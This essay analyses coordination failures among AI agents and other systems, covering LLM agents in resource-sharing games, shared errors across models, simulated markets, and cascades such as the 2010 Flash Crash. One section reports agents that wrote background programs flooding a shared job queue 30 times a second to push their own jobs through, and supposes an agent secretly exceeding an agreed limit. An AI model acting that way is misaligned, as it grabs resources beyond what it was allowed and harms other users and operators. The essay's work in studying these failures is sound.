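This is a modest standard. In the three-agent case, the resource is idle in 8 of 27 rounds and serves an agent in only 12. A schedule that had the agents take turns would never overload the resource or leave it idle.

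The baseline also changes with group size. If 100 agents share 60 places and each requests one with probability 0.6, overload occurs in about 46% of rounds, but usually by only a few agents. Lowering the probability to 0.5 reduces overload to about 2% of rounds and still fills 50 places on average. With three agents, reducing overload leaves more of the capacity unused. If each requests with probability 0.2, overload still occurs in 10% of rounds and the resource is idle in 51%.

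### Language models in the same game

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) used these baselines to judge language models. They ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents and a capacity of one or two. Each agent had access to N, C and the attendance in the last 5 to 10 rounds. It won a point for requesting the resource when there was no overload, or for staying out when there was one, and lost a point otherwise. Most agents also had a personality, such as "cautious" or "optimistic", described in one or two sentences.

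With four agents and a capacity of two, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. The smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8% of rounds, compared with 31.25% for agents deciding by coin flip. Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models reason more alike, so their requests coincide more often.

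They also warn that the comparison between model sizes is not fully controlled. Personality and the method of adding randomness varied along with size across the 43 runs, and the paper gives no confidence intervals or significance tests for the gap. Either difference could have a large effect. Among groups of three large-model agents with a single shared personality, overload ranged from 25% for cautious agents to 89% for optimists, a far wider gap than between large and small models. In some runs, the experimenters flipped each decision with probability 0.15. Four agents that always tried to request the resource would overload it in every round without these flips and in about 89% of rounds with them.

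Mori and Johnson chose the baseline to match demand to capacity, but they told the agents to maximise their own points. Against three opponents that flip fair coins, an agent wins half the time by requesting and only one time in eight by staying out, so a selfish agent would always request. In the equilibrium where all four agents randomise with the same probability, each requests about 65% of the time and overload occurs in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models' 53.8% is close to this, so no special failure of reasoning is needed to explain it. The larger models' figure is still well above 57%.

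Correlation alone can't explain an overload rate of 72.5% either. With a capacity of two, every overload involves at least three requests, so an average demand of exactly two requests per round could overload the resource in at most two thirds of rounds, however correlated the agents' choices were. A rate of 72.5% requires an average of at least 3 × 0.725, or about 2.2, requests per round. The larger models' average demand therefore exceeded capacity, whether or not their requests also tended to coincide.

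Mori and Johnson's measure of diversity supports this reading for the groups with a shared personality. It equals 3 if three agents' choices are uncorrelated and 1 if they always move together. The four groups scored between 2.88 and 2.98, and a group of coin flippers scored 2.80. Mori and Johnson caution that agents that request in nearly every round can behave almost identically and still appear uncorrelated, because correlation measures only the small variations around their high average. The formula for the variance of a group's average choice would not detect this kind of similarity.

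#### Does the clustering fit the overload rate?

Mori and Johnson also sorted 154 agents into three clusters by how they behaved:

| Cluster | Share of agents | Rounds with a request | Rounds with a request during overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 84.5% | 73.7% |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 58.6% | 20.6% |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20.0% | 18.3% |

The names are misleading, because the "Aggressive" agents requested the resource less often than the "Opportunistic" ones and obtained it most efficiently. In one series of four-agent runs, 19 of the 20 large-model agents were "Aggressive".

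This is hard to reconcile with an overload rate of 72.5%. If at least three of the four agents make a request in every overloaded round, the average agent must make a request during overload in at least about 54% of all rounds (three quarters of 72.5%). The "Aggressive" cluster averages only 20.6%. Four agents at that average could overload the resource in at most 27.5% of rounds, which is below the coin-flip baseline.

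Even if the 19 agents were so far above their cluster's average that its other 23 agents never contributed to an overload, and the one remaining large-model agent contributed in every round, the overload rate in equally weighted runs would reach only about 64%. Both results can be right if the 72.5% comes largely from other runs, but Mori and Johnson don't state which runs it covers. Until they do, the figure is weak evidence that larger models crowd a resource more.

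### Seven small models and a crossover

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents built on much smaller models, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Johnson chose models this small because phones, cars and medical devices could run them without an internet connection. The shared resource's capacity ranged from one to six.

These models don't reason about the game in words. Each receives a string of digits that records recent demand, such as "3,1,2,4,", and assigns a probability to each possible next digit. Outside code adds up the probabilities of all digits no greater than C, which gives the model's estimate, q, that the next round will stay within capacity. Each agent also has a disposition p between 0 and 1, and requests the resource with probability

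p·q + (1 − p)(1 − q)

An agent with p = 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with p = 0 does the opposite.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication. Agents at level 1 flip biased coins. At level 2, they have identical models, and their dispositions adapt to wins and losses. At level 3, they have different models and fixed dispositions. At level 4, they have different models and their dispositions adapt. Level 5 adds a program that groups agents with similar dispositions into "tribes". Moving up these levels doesn't make any single model more capable, so the paper's title is broader than what this experiment tests.

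When the resource was scarce, level 1 overloaded it least and level 2 most. When it was plentiful, levels 4 and 5 did best, with almost no overload. The curves crossed near a capacity ratio of 0.5, and Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents.

Johnson's explanation relies on the size of the tribes. The seven agents usually divided into two opposing tribes of three and one agent on its own. If the members of a tribe act together and the tribes act independently, the variance of demand is proportional to the sum of the squared tribe sizes. That sum is 3² + 3² + 1² = 19 for this division, compared with 7² = 49 for a single herd of seven. Johnson argues that tribes therefore limit swings in demand, and that sophistication starts to help once the opposing tribes fit within capacity. In support, adding tribes lowered overload by 11.9 percentage points at C = 2 and generally raised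 it when capacity was ample.

#### Testing the explanation

A much simpler group produces the same crossover. The table compares two groups of seven independent coin flippers. Each flipper in the first group requests the resource with probability C/N, while each flipper in the second requests it with probability 1/2, whatever C is.

| Capacity C | Overload at request rate C/7 | Overload at request rate 1/2 |
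|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The columns cross between C = 3 and C = 4, around a capacity ratio of 0.5, even without models, learning or tribes. At C = 1, the half-time group overloads the resource in 94% of rounds, compared with 91.5% for Johnson's level 5. Any group whose demand stays near half its size, whatever the capacity, should have a crossover near 0.5. Johnson reports a similar pattern at level 5, where average demand stayed around three to four requests when capacity was ample and did not rise towards C.

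Lower variance reduces overload when average demand is at or below capacity, but it can make overload more frequent when average demand is above capacity, because demand then seldom falls below the limit. Suppose each tribe in the 3 + 3 + 1 division flips one fair coin for all its members. At C = 2, the tribes overload the resource in 75% of rounds and seven independent agents do so in 77%. A single herd of seven that flips one coin does so in only 50%, despite its much larger variance, although each of its overloads involves all seven agents. At C = 4, the figures are 25% for the tribes and 23% for the independent agents. This toy model reproduces the direction of both effects that Johnson found for tribes, but here the tribes have a higher variance than independent agents.

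His advice for scarce resources, such as two charging stations shared by a city's seven electric cars, is to give all the cars identical cheap software. But the level 1 agents did well because the experimenter built each of them with a request probability of C/N, and the agents at the other levels didn't know C or N. In the city, somebody would have to count the cars and chargers, calculate 2/7 and install that number in every car. The shared number is a coordinating structure, and a planner who can install it could also install a rota. The level 2 agents also had identical models, but without that number, and they did worst. The comparison therefore shows the value of a well-chosen shared rule more clearly than the harm of sophistication.

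Overload rates also don't measure how much of the resource is used. At C = 6, agents at level 5 avoid overload partly by leaving two or three of the six places empty. The coin flippers at level 1 request six places on average and overload the resource in about a third of rounds. Level 5 is better if an empty place does little harm and an overload is dangerous, but a city that wants its chargers in use might prefer level 1.

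The same problem affects Johnson's finding that some agents profit while the group fails. At C = 1, agents inclined to follow their forecasts won in 84.2% of rounds at level 5. But an agent also wins by holding back during an overload. Since the resource stayed within capacity in only 8.5% of rounds, most of these wins must have come from holding back, which would leave a car with an empty battery.

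### Tests with other models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Mori and Johnson's size comparison with newer models. Johnson cites their result as confirmation that coordination also fails with large models, but omits their warning about uncontrolled differences. The earlier study *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata et al., 2025) didn't compare model sizes. It placed 20 agents in a simulated space where they could talk to one another. According to Mori and Johnson's summary, the agents formed social groups and attendance settled slightly above the threshold.

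*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tested ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, in the El Farol bar game. An agent that went to the bar got 10 points if at most six agents went and lost 2 if more did, while an agent that stayed home got 1. Every agent saw the previous round's attendance, and in some conditions agents also saw the past choices of particular others. The group's total payoff over 20 rounds, with later rounds counting slightly less, was 192 when agents saw no individual choices and 125 when every agent saw everyone's.

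For comparison, the ten agents would have earned about 128 in total if they had all stayed at home every time, and an expected total of about 510 if each had tossed a fair coin. The actual agents wasted most of what the bar offered, and extra information made them do worse.

This supports Arthur's point that common information can make choices coincide, but the evidence comes from one model in a game tuned to make attendance swing. Ilami and Heydari adjusted the payoffs and wording in pilot runs because the model otherwise tended to stay at home. In the final prompt, they told every agent that going was usually the better choice.

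### Agents that can ask again

In these games, an agent can make only one request per round. But a program that fails to get a resource can request it again a millisecond later, so demand has no built-in limit. *ToolSched* (2026) describes how this could affect agents that share a computer but run in separate containers, each unaware of the others. An agent that doesn't know why its command failed may retry continuously, which worsens the shortage that caused the failure.

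Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *HiveMind*, report a real failure of this general type. On 15 April 2026 they started 11 Claude Code agents, which write and run software, using one of Anthropic's models through a single account. Three agents lost their connections and stopped partway through their tasks after each had used about 45,000 tokens (units of text). The service had enough capacity to handle all 11 agents one after another. Agyemang and colleagues estimate that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures.

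The researchers then simulated the problem with a mock service. Five uncoordinated agents all finished, but in tests with ten or more, between 72% and 100% failed. The simulated agents gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from, so the failure rates are high by design. A program between the agents and the service cut failures to between 0% and 18%. To their surprise, its most useful function was retrying failed requests. In one test with a limit on simultaneous requests but no retries, 82% of agents still failed.

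Retries can relieve a shortage or worsen it, depending on how agents time them. The program waited roughly twice as long after each failure and added a random delay, so requests that had collided once were unlikely to collide again. It also handled all the agents' traffic, so it could respond to their combined demand.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. The agents soon wrote background programs that submitted requests 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

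Anthropic doesn't name the model or give the number of agents for this experiment, so we can't use the result to tell whether newer models behave better or worse than older ones. It also doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted. If that limit was close to 117, the excess requests were wasted but prevented few jobs from being completed.

Anthropic presents the case as a failure of conformity, in which copies of a model make the same bad decision at once. Incentives could also produce it, even among very different agents. Suppose that agents lose nothing by sending requests and the system accepts requests at random. If there are many agents, one that doubles its request rate gets nearly twice as many jobs accepted, and the others can recover their share only by doubling their rates too. Once they all have, each agent has the same share as before, but the system has twice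 as many requests to handle.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols, and says its success would depend on the agents' prompts, their motivations and the model's tendency to collaborate. A forum would help agents that flood the queue only because they can't consult one another. But an agent that secretly exceeded an agreed limit would still get more of its jobs accepted, unless the queue rejected the extra requests.

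## Errors shared by similar agents

The agents that flooded the job queue harmed one another because the queue could accept only a limited number of jobs. Similar agents can also do harm when no resource is scarce, if they all make the same mistake.

If a hundred people weigh the same parcel, each on their own kitchen scale, some scales will read a little high and others a little low, so the average will be close to the true weight. If everyone uses one scale that reads 2 kg too high, the average will also be 2 kg too high, and adding another thousand people with the same scale will not improve it. Adding members to a group reduces only the part of the average's variance that comes from independent errors.

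In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 language models 529 questions that could only be answered with an estimate, and averaged the answers of up to 30 copies of the same model. If the copies' answers had scattered independently around the truth, averaging 30 of them would have cut the error by 74% to 79%, but the median reduction was 1.7%.

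The copies had not influenced one another, but all copies of a model repeated its typical error on each question. In the median model, these typical errors made up about 91% of the variance, so thirty copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. When the copies debated for three rounds, the spread of their answers fell by 93% but the shared error barely changed, so agreement after a discussion was poor evidence that the answer was right.

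Using different models helped only a little. Teams of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. These were small open models, with at most 72 billion parameters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

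*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had a mean correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. At that correlation, averaging three forecasters is about as good as averaging 1.2 independent ones. The comparison with people is loose because the two groups forecast different questions, and errors also correlate whenever an event surprises everyone.

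### The risk floor

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, applied this reasoning to agents that trade in a market. They split each trader's action into a part that corrects a wrong price and a remainder:

action = λ × (value − price) + remainder

The coefficient λ is the trader's gain, estimated from how its orders vary with the gap between value and price. Suppose a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, and a trader usually buys 1.2 shares for each dollar of gap. The corrective part of its order is then 24 shares. If the trader buys 30, the remainder is 6.

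The remainder isn't always an error. A trader may buy less than usual because it is short of cash, or more because it has noticed a real trend. The effect on the market depends on whether the traders' remainders move together. Ross and colleagues call the shared part of the average remainder's variance the risk floor. It equals ρσ², where ρ is the mean correlation between traders' remainders and σ² is the variance of one trader's remainder.

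The estimate comes from 7 models that each answered 64 trading scenarios five times. The scenarios differed in the price gap, recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each model's five answers to a scenario were averaged, and the part that the price gap explained was removed. The remaining variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging across more models could not bring it below 0.010. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.48 between models. Averaging an unlimited number of such models would reduce the typical size of the remainder by only about 31%, and eight models would achieve most of that reduction.

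Ross and colleagues also drew groups of two to eight models at random and found that their variance closely matched the predicted curve. This is weak confirmation, because the curve follows from the definition of variance and the groups came from the same set of models. The result depends on the estimated correlation, which could arise from the models reacting sensibly to the same analysts' views.

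### Correlation and capability

Ross and colleagues found that the remainders of two models were more correlated when the pair's average capability was higher. This held whether they measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or by scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Average capability and whether the two models had the same provider together explained 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs when capability was measured by MMLU-Pro, and 47.5% when it was measured by Chatbot Arena scores.

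The reported p-values, 0.001 or lower, overstate the strength of this evidence. Seven models form 21 pairs, but each model belongs to six of them, so one unusual model can shift six data points. A fairer test would shuffle the capability scores among the seven models many times and count how often an equally strong trend appeared by chance. The models were also mostly small and cheap, and the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was well below the leading models of 2026.

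Another difficulty is that random variation lowers a correlation. Suppose two models react to analysts' views in exactly the same way, but half the variance of each remainder is random. Their correlation is then 0.5. If the models become more consistent and the random part falls to a quarter of its size, the correlation rises to 0.8. The floor doesn't change, because ρσ² is the variance the models share and only the random part has shrunk.

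Capability could therefore raise correlation without raising risk. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the floor rises only if the increase in correlation outweighs any fall in variance. But they report a single floor for all seven models and do not show whether the floor is higher for the more capable ones.

Other studies give mixed evidence on whether more capable models share more errors. According to Ross and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models agree more on wrong answers as they become more capable. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), eight models had strongly correlated errors (0.90 on average), but the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two that performed best, were almost uncorrelated (0.12). Good models may have few systematic errors left, so that their remaining errors are mostly random.

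Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of a shared provider, and concluded that buying models from more companies does not address the main cause of correlation. Their data are too limited to give this conclusion much support. They list eight models, two from each of four providers, but used only seven. If those seven came from the list, only three of the 21 pairs had the same provider.

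Using models from different providers seems to reduce shared errors only slightly. Chen (2026) tested 15 models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a provider's family and 0.46 between families on a broad mix of questions. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

Chen also showed that the average correlation between pairs of models poorly predicts how often every model fails at once. All 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about two and a half times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The ratio is uncertain because it is based on so few problems. But the risk floor relies on the same kind of average, so it could also understate rare events in which all agents err together.

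### Markets with accurate and misleading information

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in one asset for 100 rounds. The asset's value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. In each market, the language-model traders all used the same model and traded alongside "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. The price moved in proportion to total buying minus total selling, divided by the number of traders.

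With three different models, the price stayed closer to the value as language models replaced more of the noise traders. When language models made up the whole market, the results were as follows:

| Model | Gain (λ) | Mean distance between price and value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

The price stayed closest to the value with the least capable of the three models and furthest from it with the most capable. Ross and colleagues attribute this ranking to gain, because traders that placed larger orders corrected the price faster. With only three models, the test can't separate the effect of capability from the effects of gain or provider. Each condition had five random repetitions. Ross and colleagues also mention that language models worsened "peak instability" in this market, but they give no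 figures.

The pricing rule explains how correlated traders can still improve a market. Let δ be the strength with which orders move the price. If all the traders have the same gain, the gap between value and price in the next round is

(1 − δλ) × gap − δ × average remainder

A one-time shared mistake moves the price away from the value. If δλ is between 0 and 1, the traders remove part of the error in each later round. A higher gain removes it faster, but if δλ is above 1 the price overshoots, and above 2 each swing is larger than the last, as on the two roads.

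A persistent mistake instead holds the price away from the value. Suppose every trader has a gain of 1.2, and misleading news makes each one sell 24 more shares per round than it otherwise would. The price settles $20 below the value, where each trader's corrective buying offsets its extra selling, no matter how many traders there are. The risk floor wouldn't reveal this problem either, because it measures variation and the extra selling is constant.

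In the third test, Ross and colleagues introduced a persistent mistake of this kind. In every round, each agent read eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. In a comparison condition, the agents read eight generic comments that pointed in different directions. With the generic comments, all three models kept the price closer to the value than noise traders did. With the misleading comments, the average distance from the value grew as language models made up more of the market, reaching five to seven times the level in a market of noise traders alone.

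When comments were misleading, the agents often traded in the wrong direction. The share of orders that moved the price towards the value fell from 100% with generic comments to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The test shows that false information given to every agent can turn a stabilising group into a destabilising one. But the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measured whether they obeyed. Each condition had only three random repetitions. The experiment also did not vary how similar the agents were. A useful comparison would push some agents' estimates too high and others' too low, so that all the agents were equally misinformed but their errors cancelled. Ross and colleagues also did not vary the number of agents, so they have not tested in a market whether the floor stays fixed as the population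 grows.

A market of dissimilar agents might also follow a unanimous false report. In 2000, long before language models traded, a fake press release wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the company Emulex in 16 minutes. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave the same press release to three newer language models, and all three sold their entire holdings. They then simulated a market with 400 agents that made decisions in the same way, and a single fake headline caused a crash in every run. The crashes were worse because each agent sold everything in one order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle.

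Real markets may also weaken an initial consensus. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which prices, capacity and ratings responded to the agents' choices. These choices were extremely similar on the first day, but whether they stayed similar depended on the market's rules.

The second of Ross and colleagues' tests shows that similarity isn't harmful in itself. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the common objections to institutions all using one algorithm, for example to decide whom to hire or lend to, either fail or are not decisive. Raghavan and Jon Kleinberg had earlier proved that a shared algorithm can leave society worse off even if it is more accurate than each alternative. The two positions are compatible because the proof shows only that such a loss is possible.

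### Conformity among copies of one model

Anthropic has observed similar behaviour outside markets. It started 30 agents at the same time, all using the same model, and asked them to build a game. Eighteen created a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, named "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents were free to build anything impressive, and more than half wrote either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have consulted one another.

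According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their model, surrounding software and context, so agents for which all three are alike will act alike even when they have many options. Several agents choosing the same branch name is a minor nuisance, but the same tendency could lead every agent to take the same large risk.

Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more in any one round by defecting, but all players do better if everyone cooperates. The agents could communicate, and they settled on the same strategy and all defected at once, which sharply reduced their rewards.

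Similarity can't be the whole explanation for this result. Two players certain to make the same choice would earn more by cooperating, because neither could exploit the other. If the players know which round is the last, standard game theory predicts defection even between players that have nothing in common. Anthropic doesn't give the payoffs or the number of rounds, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from conformity rather than incentives.

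Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than these did, since they will have different histories and will not all use its Claude models. It still expects many agents in the same situation to behave more alike than people would. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models made more similar choices than people did when nothing rewarded agreement or disagreement. They were much better than people at games that rewarded matching choices and much worse at games that, like the El Farol bar problem, rewarded different ones.

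### The losses of August 2007

Similarity had already proved costly among human-designed trading programs. In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to choose shares suffered record losses. Many were "market neutral", meaning that they bought shares their models rated highly and sold equal amounts of borrowed shares their models rated poorly, so that the effects of a general rise or fall in the market would roughly cancel out. On 7 and 8 August, these funds lost heavily even though the main American share index rose.

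Khandani and Lo (2007) had no access to the funds' records, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and sold the best-performing ones. It lost 6.85% over three days, then gained 5.92% on Friday 10 August. Over the whole week, it lost only 0.43%.

Many funds also traded with borrowed money. Returns had shrunk as more money flowed into such strategies, and funds had borrowed more to compensate. At the level of borrowing Khandani and Lo considered realistic, the simulated strategy lost just over a quarter of its capital by Thursday evening and gained 23.67% on Friday. Funds that had reduced their positions during the week took the losses but missed part of the recovery.

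Khandani and Lo suggest that one large fund, or a few, had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. Those sales moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Many funds had them because they had looked for patterns in the same historical data and often used the same commercial risk software. As their losses grew, they cut their positions too. This was prudent for each fund, but their "unintentionally coordinated" sales pushed prices further and deepened the losses.

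The funds only partly resemble Ross and colleagues' misled traders. Those traders were wrong about the asset's value, whereas Friday's recovery suggests that the funds' models still worked. Shared positions can be dangerous even without a shared error. Khandani and Lo illustrate this with an imaginary strategy that buys shares with odd identification numbers and sells those with even ones. If enough funds adopted it, a forced sale by one would hurt all the others, even though the strategy is not based on any view about value.

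The episode also shows why correlations measured in calm periods can mislead. The funds had estimated their risks from a price history that contained no comparable forced sale of these positions. Few managers knew how many others held the same shares.

The evidence for a forced sale remains indirect. A follow-up by Khandani and Lo (2008), also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, used records of individual trades and concluded that the selling had begun in July. It also found signs that market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, put less money at risk from 8 August. The funds were then trying to leave the same positions when there were fewer firms to trade with.

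## Cascading failure

In August 2007, one hedge fund's sales caused losses at others, which then sold as well. Such cascades spread in two main ways. In a load cascade, when some agents fail, the others take on their work and become overloaded themselves. In a threshold cascade, an agent acts once enough of its neighbours have acted, without taking on any of their work.

### Failures that pass on their load

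Suppose ten servers share 850 requests a second equally, so each handles 85, and each has a limit of 100. If one server fails, the other nine handle 94 each, which is still within their limit. If a second fails, the remaining eight would need to handle 106 each, which is more than they can. The next failure raises the load to 121 each, and soon all the servers have failed. If each server normally handled 92 requests a second, a single failure would raise the load on the others to 102 each and start the collapse.

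A group of N equal servers can handle the load after losing k of them if each normally runs at no more than 1 − k/N of its capacity. For ten servers, the limit is 90% for one failure and 80% for two. The servers answer every request at both 85% and 92% of capacity, so ordinary performance doesn't show whether the group could withstand a failure. A manager who removes idle machines to save money may not find out that the group is over the limit until a server fails.

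Larger groups can lose more members before the rest are overloaded. If a hundred servers each carry a load of 92 and can handle 100, the group can lose eight. But if a faulty software update stops ten of them together, each of the other ninety must carry about 102, so correlated failures can cancel the advantage of size.

The outcome also depends on where a failed server's load goes. If the ten servers form a ring and the load goes only to the two neighbours, each neighbour's load rises from 85 to 127.5, and one failure is enough to start a cascade. The neighbours would survive only if the normal load were below about 67.

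Power grids are partly uncoordinated, because when a line fails, physical laws rather than a planner determine how its current spreads over the remaining lines. The U.S.–Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) traced the blackout of 14 August 2003 to northern Ohio, where three high-voltage lines, all carrying less than their rated load, sagged into trees and switched off within about 40 minutes. Each loss pushed more current onto other lines, until an overloaded line switched off and the failure spread within minutes to eight American states and Ontario. About 50 million people lost power. Relays, which disconnect lines to protect them, caused much of the spread, because each protected its own line by shifting current onto others.

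### Agents that act when their neighbours do

Duncan Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, studied agents that watch their neighbours and act once the share that have acted reaches a threshold. In one of his examples, the threshold is 18%, so one acting neighbour is enough to make an agent with five neighbours act (20%), but not an agent with six (17%). A single action can therefore start spreading only through agents with at most five neighbours.

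To see how far it gets, suppose that chance alone determines who is linked to whom, and that agents have z neighbours on average. Follow a link from an agent that has acted to one of its neighbours. That neighbour has j further links, where j follows a Poisson distribution (the usual distribution for counts of random events) with mean z. It acts only if j is at most 4, since it then has at most five neighbours in all. The average number of further links that the action can travel along is

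z × (probability that j is at most 3)

The action soon dies out if this number is below 1, but can spread through much of the network if it is above 1.

| Average number of neighbours | Further links opened per neighbour reached |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 0.34 |

Cascades are possible when z, the average number of neighbours per agent, is between about 1 and 5.8. In a sparser network, agents form small disconnected groups, so an action cannot spread beyond the group where it began. In a denser network, most agents have so many neighbours that a single one has little influence on them. Moderately connected networks are the most exposed because they have enough links for an action to spread far and still contain many agents that a single neighbour can influence.

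Watts found that near the upper limit, nearly all disturbances die out, but a rare one spreads through almost the whole network. A group in this range could absorb thousands of small shocks and then collapse after one that looks no different, so a long record of recovery is weak evidence of safety.

Diversity damped the swings in the models of delayed information, but its effect on cascades is mixed. Watts found that more varied thresholds made his networks more vulnerable, because some agents then react to almost anything and trigger the others. Varied numbers of neighbours made random networks less vulnerable.

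Dense networks are also safe only when the shock is small. If a false report makes a random 20% of all agents act at once, an agent with 80 neighbours will typically see about 16 of them act, enough to exceed its 18% threshold. Most agents then follow, however many neighbours they have. Errors that similar agents share can therefore start a cascade in a network that would have absorbed any one agent's mistake.

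### Overload that outlasts its cause

A failed server in the first example stops working, but many computer services fail with every machine still running at full speed and getting almost nothing useful done.

In a metastable failure, a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state, and the system's own feedback keeps it there after the shock has passed. Nathan Bronson and colleagues described such failures in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), drawing on years of running large systems.

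Charapko (2024) gives a hypothetical example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750. A brief surge overloads it, and requests wait in the queue so long that the programs that sent them stop waiting and send them again. The servers then spend their time on abandoned requests. If nearly every request misses its deadline and each sender retries once, the normal 750 requests a second become 1,500, and the overload continues after the surge has ended.

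Charapko puts the safe level at 500 requests a second, consistent with one retry per request, which would double the load to the service's capacity of 1,000. Between 500 and 1,000, the service runs normally but is vulnerable to a shock that overloads it. Operators must then cut the load below 500 to restore service, which means turning away a third of its ordinary users. If senders retried three times instead of once, the safe level would fall to 250.

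Bronson and colleagues treat the feedback loop, rather than the event that triggered it, as the root cause. If an engineer fixes only the network fault that caused the surge, a different fault can produce the same failure later. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

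*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) attributes at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the previous decade to metastable failures. Slides by Huang (2022) on the same survey list 21 such failures, at large cloud providers and at smaller companies and projects. Engineers' mistakes triggered about 45% of them and surges in load about 35%, and retries sustained more than half. The outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours. The survey drew on more than 600 public incident reports, so it largely misses failures that companies kept private or that ended before anybody wrote a report.

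Retrying makes sense for any one program, because most network errors are brief. In Agyemang and colleagues' tests, well-spaced retries rescued most of the agents.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Both kinds of cascade can happen in financial markets within minutes. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with American share prices already falling, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. The staffs of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (2010) reconstructed what followed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

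The program targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. These firms hold only a small number of contracts at a time, so they soon began to resell them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

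This reselling raised the trading volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. The fund's program sold faster in response, because it aimed to make its sales 9% of the volume. At that rate, 27,000 trades would lead it to sell about 2,400 more contracts. The E-mini's price fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds, after which the price began to recover.

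By then the trouble had reached individual shares. Many firms had set their trading programs to pause after a large price movement so that staff could check for errors. Each pause left fewer buyers, which made the next price movement larger and led more firms to pause. Investors' orders were then matched with quotes at absurd prices that nobody had expected to be used. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices more than 60% away from those of moments earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. Most prices were back to normal by three o'clock.

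The E-mini phase resembles a load cascade, with traders' limits on how much they would hold corresponding to server capacity. The pauses in individual shares resemble a threshold cascade, except that firms reacted to prices rather than directly to one another.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. They found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell, which is evidence against a malfunctioning program as the cause. The selling that day was too large for their usual trading to absorb.

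How much the fund's program contributed is still disputed. An earlier sale of similar size by the same company took account of price and time, and lasted more than five hours. This suggests that the 9% rule mattered, but the market was also calmer during the earlier sale. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and said that these had contributed to the crash. Regulators had not mentioned him in their 2010 findings.

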